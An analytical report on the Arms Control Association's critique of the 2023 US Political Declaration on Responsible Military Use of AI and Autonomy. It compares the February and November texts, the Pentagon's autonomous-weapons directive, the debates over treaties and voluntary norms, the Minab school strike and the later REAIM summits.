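# The Arms Control Association's response to the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military AI

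## What the Declaration asks of states, and who was judging it

On 16 February 2023, the U.S. Department of State presented its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). It listed voluntary guidelines for armed forces that develop or use AI, and American officials hoped that other governments would endorse it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), published the same day, called the Declaration a positive signal but an inadequate response to the militarisation of AI and the risks of lethal autonomous weapons. American officials reissued the Declaration in November 2023 with changes, some of them substantial.

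### The Association and its publications

The Arms Control Association is a nonpartisan membership organisation in Washington that promotes public understanding of and support for arms control. It began as a project of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and became independent in 1972, according to its *50 Years of History and Accomplishments*. It works mainly on nuclear weapons, and military AI is a smaller and newer part of its work. Three people spoke for it on the Declaration: Michael Klare, a senior visiting fellow who is now also secretary of its board; Shannon Bugos, then a senior policy analyst; and Daryl Kimball, the executive director. Bonnie Jenkins, who promoted the Declaration in 2023 as under secretary of state for arms control, has since joined the board.

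The Association's publications differ in authority. Its statements, and its submissions to governments and international bodies, give the organisation's position. Reports by its fellows give their own analysis, as in Klare's *Assessing the Dangers*, a study of emerging military technologies and nuclear stability published about a week before the Declaration. The Association's magazine, Arms Control Today, carries news and commentary, and its policy is that the opinions in it should be attributed solely to the authors, even when they are on the Association's staff. The February statement mixes the organisation's position with individual views. It attributes the verdict to the Association's "experts" and makes most of the argument through quotations from Klare and Bugos. Only Kimball, at the end, uses "we" and urges governments to start negotiations.

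### Weapons, software and law

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can choose and attack targets on its own once someone has switched it on. A ship's gun that automatically picks out and fires at incoming missiles fits the definition, even if a sailor can override it. A decision-support system is software that suggests targets or courses of action to a human commander, who remains responsible for the decision. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to the use of both. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain.

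A group of governmental experts has been the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons since its creation in 2016. It meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and decides by consensus, so a few states can block a result that most others want. By October 2023 the group had not even agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published by Cambridge University Press for the American Society of International Law. A clear majority of states favoured a binding instrument, but the United States opposed one.

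### What each measure requires

The Declaration creates no legal duties, and none of its measures prohibits a weapon or a use. Steene and Jenks (2023) note the lack of legal duties in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the November text. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the Declaration, but Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, did not. They explain that "military AI capabilities" includes weapons and decision-support systems, but also intelligence analysis, recruitment and payroll. The measures are so general partly because the same sentence has to suit both an armed drone and an accounting program.

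The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains ten measures, lettered A to J. Measure A says states should ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles. Under Measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", so that their forces use AI consistently with their legal obligations. A legal review, normally done before a weapon enters service, examines whether the state could use it lawfully. Such reviews are only an example, and Steene and Jenks mention training and procedures for reporting violations as other possible steps.

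Measure C calls for senior officials to oversee AI with "high-consequence applications". Each state decides which officials and which applications qualify. The measure covers development and deployment. Steene and Jenks point out that it does not cover use, which they place under the measures on law, care and training.

The Declaration asks states to take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias. Steene and Jenks defend the word "minimise" because eliminating bias is unattainable, and "unintended" because some bias is deliberate, as when an army wants promotion software to favour a specialism it is short of. The Declaration also asks states to ensure that relevant personnel exercise "appropriate care", and that their own defence staff can inspect and audit the methods, data and documentation behind a system. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that this gives no access to anyone outside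 the state's defence establishment.

The Declaration calls for training that gives the people who use a system, or approve its use, enough understanding of its capabilities and limits to make judgments in context and to resist automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's recommendation without thinking. Each state decides how much training this takes.

The last three measures concern engineering. Each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses". States should test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should make sure that its critical safety features have not degraded. States should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks read the testing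 and safeguard measures as proportional, with stricter precautions where a failure would do more damage. That is a sensible engineering rule, but the Declaration sets no minimum and leaves each state to judge the risk of the systems it wants.

Endorsing states pledge that they "will" implement the measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about implementation, continue discussions and encourage other states to join. The Declaration has no reporting schedule and no outside body to examine what they release.

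### The debt to Pentagon Directive 3000.09

Much of this was already American policy. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's internal policy on such weapons, dates from 2012, and the revised version took effect on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the summit in The Hague. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision to reporters, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon system.

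The Directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed so that the people who command or operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapons use force. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development begins, and the vice chairman and two under secretaries must approve it again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or will otherwise stop or get new input from the operator. They also check for adequate testing and a legal review.

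Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from senior review. Certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles are also exempt, as are autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

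The Directive also reproduces five AI Ethical Principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Declaration borrows most clearly from these principles. Its February text repeats, almost word for word, the "deliberate steps" against unintended bias, the "explicit, well-defined uses" and the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system. Steene and Jenks cite the Directive's senior reviews as an example of the oversight in measure C. But unlike the Directive, the Declaration does not specify a level of official, require two-stage approval or attach a checklist, so the United States was proposing to other states something looser than its own rules.

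Those domestic rules have weaknesses too. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, published in Arms Control Today, Liang (2026) noted that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The Directive is also a policy that a president can order the Pentagon to change, and Liang reported that President Trump ordered the department to rewrite it on 5 June 2026.

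### February and November compared

The February text had twelve guidelines, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* listed in full. Ten of them correspond to the ten November measures.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement principles for military AI | Armed forces adopt and implement "these principles"; "publish" is gone |
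| Law | "Effective steps", such as legal reviews | "Appropriate steps", such as legal reviews; states also consider how AI could help protect civilians |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No clause |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence capabilities | "All" is gone; officials oversee "effectively and appropriately" |
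| Bias | "Deliberate steps" | "Proactive steps" |
| Care | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
| Auditing | Auditable methods, data and documentation | Also transparent, but to the state's own defence personnel |
| Training | Enough understanding for judgments in context | The same, and mitigation of automation bias |
| Defined uses | Explicit and well defined | Unchanged |
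| Testing | Rigorous, over the whole life cycle; a monitoring process for self-learning systems | The same testing; monitoring is one possible way to protect safety features |
| Unintended behaviour | Designers build in detection and shutdown | "Appropriate safeguards", with detection and shutdown as examples |
| Further discussion | Includes how to apply the practices to exports | Moves to the closing pledges; exports are gone |

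Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that, apart from the nuclear clause, the changes were either improvements or "exceedingly minor". He singled out the transparency requirement and the reference to automation bias as improvements. The new preamble is also broader, since it requires all military use of AI to comply with applicable international law, while the February preamble mentioned only humanitarian law in armed conflict. The revision keeps the commitment to further discussion among its closing pledges, although Depp reported that it had been abandoned.

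Depp's judgment is too generous to some of the other edits. Under the February version, states were to design their systems so that people could detect unintended consequences and shut down a system that did not behave as intended. The November version lists these abilities only as examples of safeguards, so a state could choose others. Its measure on care also drops the reference to human judgment, which is the core of the Pentagon's own policy. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in four of the twelve February guidelines and six of the ten November measures. Such wording makes it easier for dozens of governments with different forces and laws to agree, but it also makes it harder to show that one of them has fallen short.

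The February version of the Declaration said states should "maintain human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The November version does not mention nuclear weapons. Depp writes that many signatories were reluctant to agree to a constraint on nuclear weapons because they thought it would legitimise the weapons. The deletion made little difference to American policy, because the United States had made the same commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and in a joint statement with Britain and France. But with this clause and the phrase about human judgment both gone, none of the Declaration's ten measures expressly requires human control, although the preamble still refers to "a responsible human chain of command and control".

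### Who endorsed it, and which text the Association judged

No other government publicly endorsed the February version. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states, including the United States, had endorsed the Declaration. By 13 November, 45 foreign governments had joined the United States, according to Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*. They included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea but not China, Amber Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The count was 54 when the endorsing states held their first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). India, Pakistan and Israel, all nuclear-armed, had not signed by then, Depp noted. The United States later suspended its work on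 the Declaration.

The Association judged the twelve-point February text, before any of this. Its main objection, that states can endorse principles and then break them without consequence, applies to both versions, since both are voluntary. But the February text still had the nuclear clause, which dealt with a danger the Association was already studying. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* noted at the time that Klare, in the report published the week before, had urged American, Chinese and Russian officials to consider limits on automated decision-making devices linked to nuclear command systems. The Association does not appear to have issued a comparable statement on the November version.

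## The argument that principles without enforcement are not enough

In the Arms Control Association's February 2023 statement, Klare allowed that the American principles might be "comprehensive and commendable", but argued that they were not formal rules and so were "not readily enforceable". Any state, including the United States, could endorse the Declaration, claim to be following it and violate it "with impunity". He feared that armed forces might use autonomous weapons to kill people "in an abusive and indiscriminate manner", and that principles would not adequately protect against this. Kimball concluded for the Association that governments at the CCW should start negotiations on autonomous weapons and make sure that people keep control over decisions to use lethal force.

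### Bugos on the American motive

Bugos also traced the American framework to the CCW expert group, where many states wanted a binding ban on autonomous weapons that can kill people. The United States and other technologically advanced military powers had resisted negotiations there. On this reading, Washington offered principles because it was under pressure to accept a treaty.

Some of the record supports her. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, noted in its review of Directive 3000.09 that the United States had opposed new international law on these weapons and argued for voluntary commitments. In 2021 the United States proposed a "code of conduct" in the multilateral talks and won little support. So American diplomats had been seeking a voluntary text for about two years before the summit in The Hague.

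Other evidence suggests a less defensive motive. Much of the Declaration's wording came from the Pentagon's own ethical principles. The Declaration also covers payroll software, which a text written only to head off a weapons ban would hardly need to mention. The Association's statement noted that the United States had joined an Austrian-led declaration of concern about autonomous weapons in October 2022. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) quotes that declaration's call for "appropriate rules and measures, such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints", which leaves room for both a treaty and a declaration. The record shows that Washington preferred voluntary commitments to a treaty, but not that blocking a treaty was the Declaration's main purpose, and Bugos cited no official or document on that point.

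### Klare's "green light"

Klare was also sceptical of the rules the United States had written for itself. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, he said the revised Directive might sound like extra layers of control, but he thought it was meant to give "a green light to commanders and project managers", because they now knew which steps to follow and which criteria to meet. The 2012 version had required senior review of some weapons without explaining how to obtain it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a longtime advocate of military drones and AI, saw the change in much the same way.

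Klare also pointed out to Human Rights Watch that the wording had changed. The phrase "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the 2023 Directive and nowhere in the original. Developers once had to "ensure" that a weapon was robust enough to minimise failures, but now they need tests that give sufficient confidence that it is.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) comes close to confirming Klare's description, although Horowitz regards the result as a strength. His Pentagon office rewrote the Directive, and he recalls that many people in the department wrongly believed it prohibited autonomous weapons. He complains that such myths still slow adoption of the weapons. In his view, the policy both enables them and ensures they work as intended. It still has some hurdles, since a weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail its legal review.

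### Where a declaration fits in the Association's own plan

The Association did not dismiss voluntary steps. It published *Assessing the Dangers* on 7 February 2023, nine days before the statement, and in it Klare argued that no single treaty could cover AI, cyberweapons and hypersonic missiles together. He proposed a sequence that starts with what is politically achievable and ends with binding law:

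1. **Awareness-building.** Advocates and governments teach officials and the public about the risks, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has done for autonomous weapons.
2. **Track 2 and Track 1.5 diplomacy.** Scientists and arms control experts from rival countries meet informally, and people with government ties join them later.
3. **Unilateral and joint initiatives.** States restrain themselves, alone or in groups, for example through codes of conduct and transparency requirements.
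4. **Strategic stability talks.** Senior American, Chinese and Russian officials discuss the dangers and try out confidence-building measures, from a shared dictionary of terms to small tests of verification.
5. **Bilateral and multilateral arrangements.** Governments begin with nonbinding agreements and move on to treaties as trust grows.

The Declaration belongs in the third step. If the major powers had joined, it could also have served as the nonbinding start of the fifth step, for which Klare describes a possible code of conduct based on the Pentagon's ethical principles. The code would add one major provision, that people keep ultimate control over all instruments of war, including software that helps commanders decide. The February Declaration had a comparable clause only for nuclear weapons.

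An early step in a longer plan can therefore be both a "positive signal" and "inadequate". However, in Klare's sequence, rival powers talk at length before they negotiate treaties, whereas Kimball wanted CCW members to begin negotiations at once. They differ partly because *Assessing the Dangers* is mainly about nuclear escalation between three powers, while Kimball was speaking about autonomous weapons, which diplomats had already discussed for years.

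### Principles can turn into rules

Klare's opening premise, that the Declaration contains principles and no rules, is accurate, but a defence ministry can turn a principle into a rule. The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles in 2020, published a plan for carrying them out in June 2022 and wrote them into the Directive in January 2023, so weapons programmes now have to comply with them. A ministry that took the Declaration seriously could make testing a condition of purchase, teach officers about automation bias, or set up legal reviews where it had none, all without waiting for a treaty. Horowitz presents the Directive and the Declaration together as a "role model" for countries that are still writing their policies.

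It is less clear how much the principles changed at the Pentagon. Klare complained in *Assessing the Dangers* that the 2022 plan merely repeated them and attached a blueprint for further action. Horowitz himself describes the Directive's requirements as ones that every weapon already had to meet. If he is right, the principles added little in the United States, and any large effect would have to come in countries with weaker procedures.

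Outsiders also have trouble seeing whether anyone applies the rules. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the Directive's senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official told them he could not comment on individual systems. The waiver for urgent need and the president's June 2026 order to rewrite the policy make the rules even less dependable. A voluntary norm can help a ministry that wants to restrain itself, but it gives other governments no way to constrain a ministry that changes its mind.

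### Treaties get broken too

Klare infers "not readily enforceable" from "not formal rules", which assumes that formal rules are easier to enforce. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find little support for this in the history of arms control. Armies used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits missile exports, has had some success although it is not legally binding, and the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying neutron bombs without any formal agreement.

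Lamberth and Scharre argue that reciprocity, the fear that an enemy will respond in kind, keeps states from breaking the rules. They cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

In *Assessing the Dangers*, Klare accepts that a nonbinding pledge can be enforced, which counts against the statement published nine days later. He suggests that the nuclear powers could promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. He quotes the physicist James Acton's view that such a promise would be "enforceable" without a treaty, because each side could detect an intrusion and retaliate.

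The Declaration is poorly suited to enforcement through retaliation. A government would rarely know that a rival had trained its officers badly or skipped a software audit, and it could hardly retaliate by training its own officers badly. Lamberth and Scharre also find that simple, complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The Declaration, which asks for "appropriate" care and "appropriate" safeguards, is far from a simple ban. Lamberth and Scharre do see some value in formal agreements, which clarify what each side expects, and they note that domestic institutions make democracies slower to abandon a treaty after an opponent has broken it. Even so, the Association's verdict is stronger if it rests on the Declaration's vagueness and on how little outsiders can observe than on its lack of legal force, because a vague treaty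 would have much the same problems.

Verification is a more serious difficulty for anyone who wants binding rules. An autonomous weapon can look just like a remotely operated one, and a state could change the software as soon as the inspectors had left. Lamberth and Scharre consider four ways round this:

- **Inspect the software.** Inspectors would need continuous monitoring, or code fixed permanently in hardware, and both could expose a weapon's weaknesses to rivals.
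- **Limit what is visible.** States could ban all small armed drones, for instance, and not only the autonomous ones.
- **Regulate behaviour.** States could agree on how autonomous ships act near other vessels. This would not work for AI inside nuclear command and control, which an adversary cannot watch.
- **Control computing hardware.** Restrictions on advanced chips can limit who trains the most capable models, but they do much less once a trained model is in circulation.

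None of these is easy, and the second would forbid many weapons that nobody objects to. But voluntary norms have the same problem, because a government that cannot inspect a rival's software cannot check a voluntary promise about it either. States may tolerate that uncertainty in a declaration because they give up so little by endorsing one. Some bans also work with limited verification. A protocol to the CCW prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, and it defines them by their intended use, without limiting their power. Lamberth and Scharre count it as a success so far, but they add that arms control succeeds most often with weapons of little military value, and armed forces expect a great deal from AI.

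### Whether the major military powers would accept limits

A ban may not reduce the harm, however grave, if the states with the most advanced weapons don't join. Klare blamed American and Russian opposition for the failure to agree on a prohibition at the CCW. He also conceded that formal agreements between Washington and Beijing or Moscow would be difficult, a point DefenseScoop highlighted in *Unchecked military adoption of emerging technologies comes with catastrophic risks, report warns*.

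The Declaration faced a similar obstacle, since it did not attract China even without imposing legal duties. There is also a case for starting early with willing states. Lamberth and Scharre observe that armed forces may give up a weapon more easily before they depend on it, and that one agreement often helps bring about another, as the ban on landmines probably did for the ban on cluster munitions. These points support beginning negotiations, but they are weak evidence that a treaty among willing states would restrain the United States, Russia or China.

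Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability that nobody can count and cap like missiles. They say China would sign an agreement and cheat, while the rule of law would oblige the United States to comply. As precedents, they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They would instead deny China and its allies chips, manufacturing tools, software and talent. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing much of their case on verification.

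Their objection is strongest against limits on how capable AI systems may become. The Association instead asked for human control over the use of force, which a state could accept without giving up any chips. Their view of American law even supports Klare's argument, because if courts and officials would hold the United States to a treaty, a treaty would constrain it more than a declaration does. Export controls have no bearing on how the United States uses the AI it already has.

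### A hard case: the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, reported at least 157 people killed, most of them children; other counts are higher. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officials told the newspaper that human error, not new technology, was probably the cause.

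AI's role in the Iran school strike is disputed. American forces were choosing targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, ranks targets and suggests how to attack them. Klare (2026) wrote in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, in the May issue of Arms Control Today, that it was "unclear" whether AI had contributed to the strike and that officials considered outdated maps the most likely cause. He also mentioned a preliminary assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign gave a different account to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They said the compound had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed the school.

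Later reporting gave AI a larger role. Erfan (2026), in the partisan newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September. Despite the headline, the officials Bloomberg cited named several causes: stale intelligence, deep cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and overreliance on AI during a campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Some personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

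Most of the Declaration's measures are relevant to the Minab strike only if AI played a part in it. If Maven did contribute, at least six subjects in the November text are relevant.

| What the Declaration asks for | The question at Minab | What outsiders can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | Did commanders take feasible precautions to confirm a military target? | Satellite images showed a school by 2018; no official account of the checks |
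| Senior oversight | Who approved Maven's deployment for this kind of work? | Nothing specific to this strike |
| Care and training | Did reviewers know Maven's limits, and have time to question its output? | Only accounts from unnamed officials |
| Auditable data and methods | Where did the target come from, and who revalidated it? | Conflicting reports; the records are the Pentagon's |
| Explicit, well-defined uses | Was Maven supposed to catch stale intelligence? | Palantir disclaims that task; some personnel reportedly expected it |
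| Testing and safeguards | Had anyone tested the system with outdated data? | No published results; Palantir added a check for inconsistent intelligence afterwards |

Outsiders learned far more about the explosion than about the decision behind it. Journalists and monitors located the site, counted the dead and verified video of an American-type cruise missile hitting the base next door. They learned from leaks that an analyst had noticed the change of use in 2019. The warning had no effect, and the military kept revalidating the school as a target, according to a letter to the defense secretary from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026). Nothing in the Declaration would have entitled another government, or the families, to see the target file. Its auditing measure serves the state's own defense personnel, and its pledge to publish "appropriate information" covers implementation in general.

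The Pentagon has withheld its own findings. In March a White House spokesperson said the department would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. Lawmakers cited by KEYT, a California television station, said a general from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, submitted a first version in April, but the command then held on to it. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators demanded the complete report and an unclassified version by 20 July. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect no release before 3 November.

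This fits Klare's warning about impunity, but it also exposes a gap in his remedy. International humanitarian law already bound the United States at Minab, including by requiring it to take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to do so. By mid-October, more than seven months after the strike, these binding duties had produced no public accounting. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not clearly have applied either, because according to every published account, people reviewed and approved the target.

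## The Hague and Seoul summits, and how far the voluntary commitments held

American officials presented the Declaration at the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague, which also produced a separate voluntary text. REAIM summits bring governments together with companies, academics and campaign groups to discuss the responsible military use of AI, and governments can endorse a joint document at the end. The Dutch government organised the first summit, with South Korea as co-host, and counted about 2,000 delegates. The second was held in Seoul in September 2024 and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

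The REAIM summits cover every military use of AI, including decision-support systems, intelligence and logistics, but consider only nonbinding measures. The CCW expert group discusses only lethal autonomous weapons, but its work could lead to a treaty. A single state's objection can block the expert group, but a government that dislikes a REAIM document can only decline to endorse it. The lists of endorsing states are therefore a fair measure of each text's support.

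### The Hague and Belén

Klare (2023), in *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons*, a news report for the April issue of Arms Control Today, compared the summit in The Hague with a regional conference in Belén, Costa Rica. In The Hague, the United States and other participants favoured voluntary measures that would let armed forces use AI safely and responsibly. In Belén, Latin American officials called for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. According to Klare, the United States, Britain and many of their allies wanted codes of conduct, while Austria, most Latin American countries and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted a ban or binding restrictions. He thought the split could lead to a "dual approach", in which some states adopted voluntary rules and others pursued a treaty outside the CCW.

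Klare wrongly placed the Belén conference before the summit in The Hague. By his own dates, the summit took place on 15 and 16 February and the conference on 23 and 24 February, so the voluntary text cannot have been a reply to the Latin American call for a treaty.

Some states supported both the voluntary commitments and a treaty. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, list Ecuador, El Salvador and Palestine among the sponsors of a draft CCW protocol on autonomous weapons in May 2023. All three had endorsed the voluntary text in The Hague three months earlier, and evidently did not see it as a substitute for a treaty.

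Klare described the voluntary approach through the Declaration and a speech by Jenkins, but did not mention the REAIM Call to Action, which the summit itself adopted. The Call to Action is softer than the Declaration. In most of its 25 points, the endorsing governments recognise a problem or invite someone to study it. They accept that they cannot foresee all the consequences of military AI. They note that an armed force may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly and may cause inadvertent harm if it does so before proper testing. They stress safeguards, human oversight, careful handling of data and training for users.

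The Call to Action does not contain the word "weapon". Its firmest promise is that governments "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions. Its practical requests are for national strategies, more research and the exchange of good practices, including by companies as far as national security and trade secrets allow.

China and the United States both endorsed the Call to Action. They are on the list of 57 countries and territories that the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published on the second day of the Hague summit. Some later reporting is wrong about China's endorsement. A Reuters article in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), described the endorsers in both The Hague and Seoul as "around 60 nations, excluding China", which is true only of Seoul.

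China has been willing to accept some voluntary commitments on military AI. It never joined the US-led Declaration, but it signed the Call to Action at the Hague summit, where Washington presented the Declaration. China may have treated the two texts differently because the Call to Action committed states to less, or because two middle powers sponsored it.

### Seoul

Arms Control Today covered the summits again in October 2024. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, reported that 61 countries had signed the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action and that 30, including China, had not, despite the Blueprint's "relatively unrestrictive proposals". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson gave no reason for not signing but said China would stay "open and constructive". Klare and Liang quoted the Blueprint's call for national strategies and standards, and its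 suggestion of safeguards against malfunctions and bias. About a third of their article dealt with Seoul, and most of the rest covered the UN secretary-general's report on autonomous weapons and the latest CCW talks.

Most of the Blueprint that REAIM (2024) published can fairly be called "relatively unrestrictive." None of its 20 paragraphs contains a prohibition. One stresses that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation, and another calls for "flexible, balanced, and realistic" governance. Several of the stronger-sounding provisions commit states only to further discussion.

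Still, the Blueprint is more specific than the Call to Action. It names five applications that deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Its principles state that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that human involvement includes measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. American officials had removed the phrase about human judgment from the Declaration's measures less than a year earlier.

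Klare and Liang did not mention the paragraph on nuclear weapons, in which the signatories call it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in every action critical to a decision on nuclear use. Fortune (2024) opened its report on the summit with this point. The wording is almost identical to that of the nuclear clause American officials cut from the Declaration in November 2023. An extra phrase, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", seems designed to reassure states that feared legitimising the weapons.

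The omission is surprising because the magazine specialises in nuclear arms control and Klare, who co-wrote the article, had studied this danger for the Association. The paragraph creates no legal duty, but it gave 61 governments a common position on one concrete use of AI. It also brought back, with slightly different wording and a wider group of sponsors, a clause that had been dropped from another voluntary text.

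### A Coruña

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that the next summit's document, A Coruña's Pathways to Action, left out the earlier paragraph on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. An independent commission set up at The Hague summit had recommended a legally binding agreement on the subject in September 2025. RSIS found the omission unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on their arsenals. But the United States had accepted such language in Seoul, so having nuclear weapons does not alone explain the change.

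In other respects, the Pathways document is more practical than the earlier two. Dawn reported that it includes risk assessments, robust testing, clear chains of command and, "where consistent with national security", the sharing of information about national oversight. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even though the document was nonbinding.

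Support fell sharply. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 endorsed the document on the day, or about two in five, compared with about two-thirds in Seoul. Governments kept adding their names afterward, so RSIS counted 40 endorsers three weeks after the summit, and a later list, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45. The fairest comparison uses the totals from the summits themselves, which rose from 57 to 61 and then fell to 35.

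| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsers at the summit | 57 | 61 | 35, later 45 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Human control over nuclear use | Absent | Included | Absent |

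Only 33 of the 57 governments that endorsed the Hague document in 2023 also signed in A Coruña, Spain. The 24 missing governments include the United States and China, as well as Poland and all three Baltic states. Twelve newcomers signed, including Ukraine, Kenya, nuclear-armed Pakistan, and Austria, which Klare had counted among the supporters of a treaty in 2023. A government that did not sign in A Coruña has not necessarily renounced what it endorsed in 2023, since the texts differ. But most of the missing 24 had endorsed a vaguer document and did not endorse a more demanding one.

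International politics probably mattered as much as the text. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries wary of signing joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while Russia and China move fast.

Chinese officials did not reject the principles. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the head of the Chinese delegation said weapon systems should always remain under human control and called for rules based on broad consensus, with a role for the UN. A Beijing Daily reporter attributed China's refusal to sign to doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use", fear that the rules would lock in Western technological dominance, and a wish for room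 to develop its own systems. This is a journalist's account, not a government statement, but it fits China's preference for UN talks.

Arms Control Today does not appear to have published a report on the A Coruña summit, but its readers could follow the American retreat from international talks in Klare's reports on the UN.

### The United States steps back

In July 2026, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reported that the United States had also suspended its work on the Declaration, despite considerable support for it among like-minded states. The work had probably stopped months earlier, since Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* was already describing in February the training and advice that the Declaration had "previously" offered to other states. Just Security did not report that the United States had withdrawn its endorsement, but the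 Declaration has no secretariat, so it depended heavily on the US government to run it.

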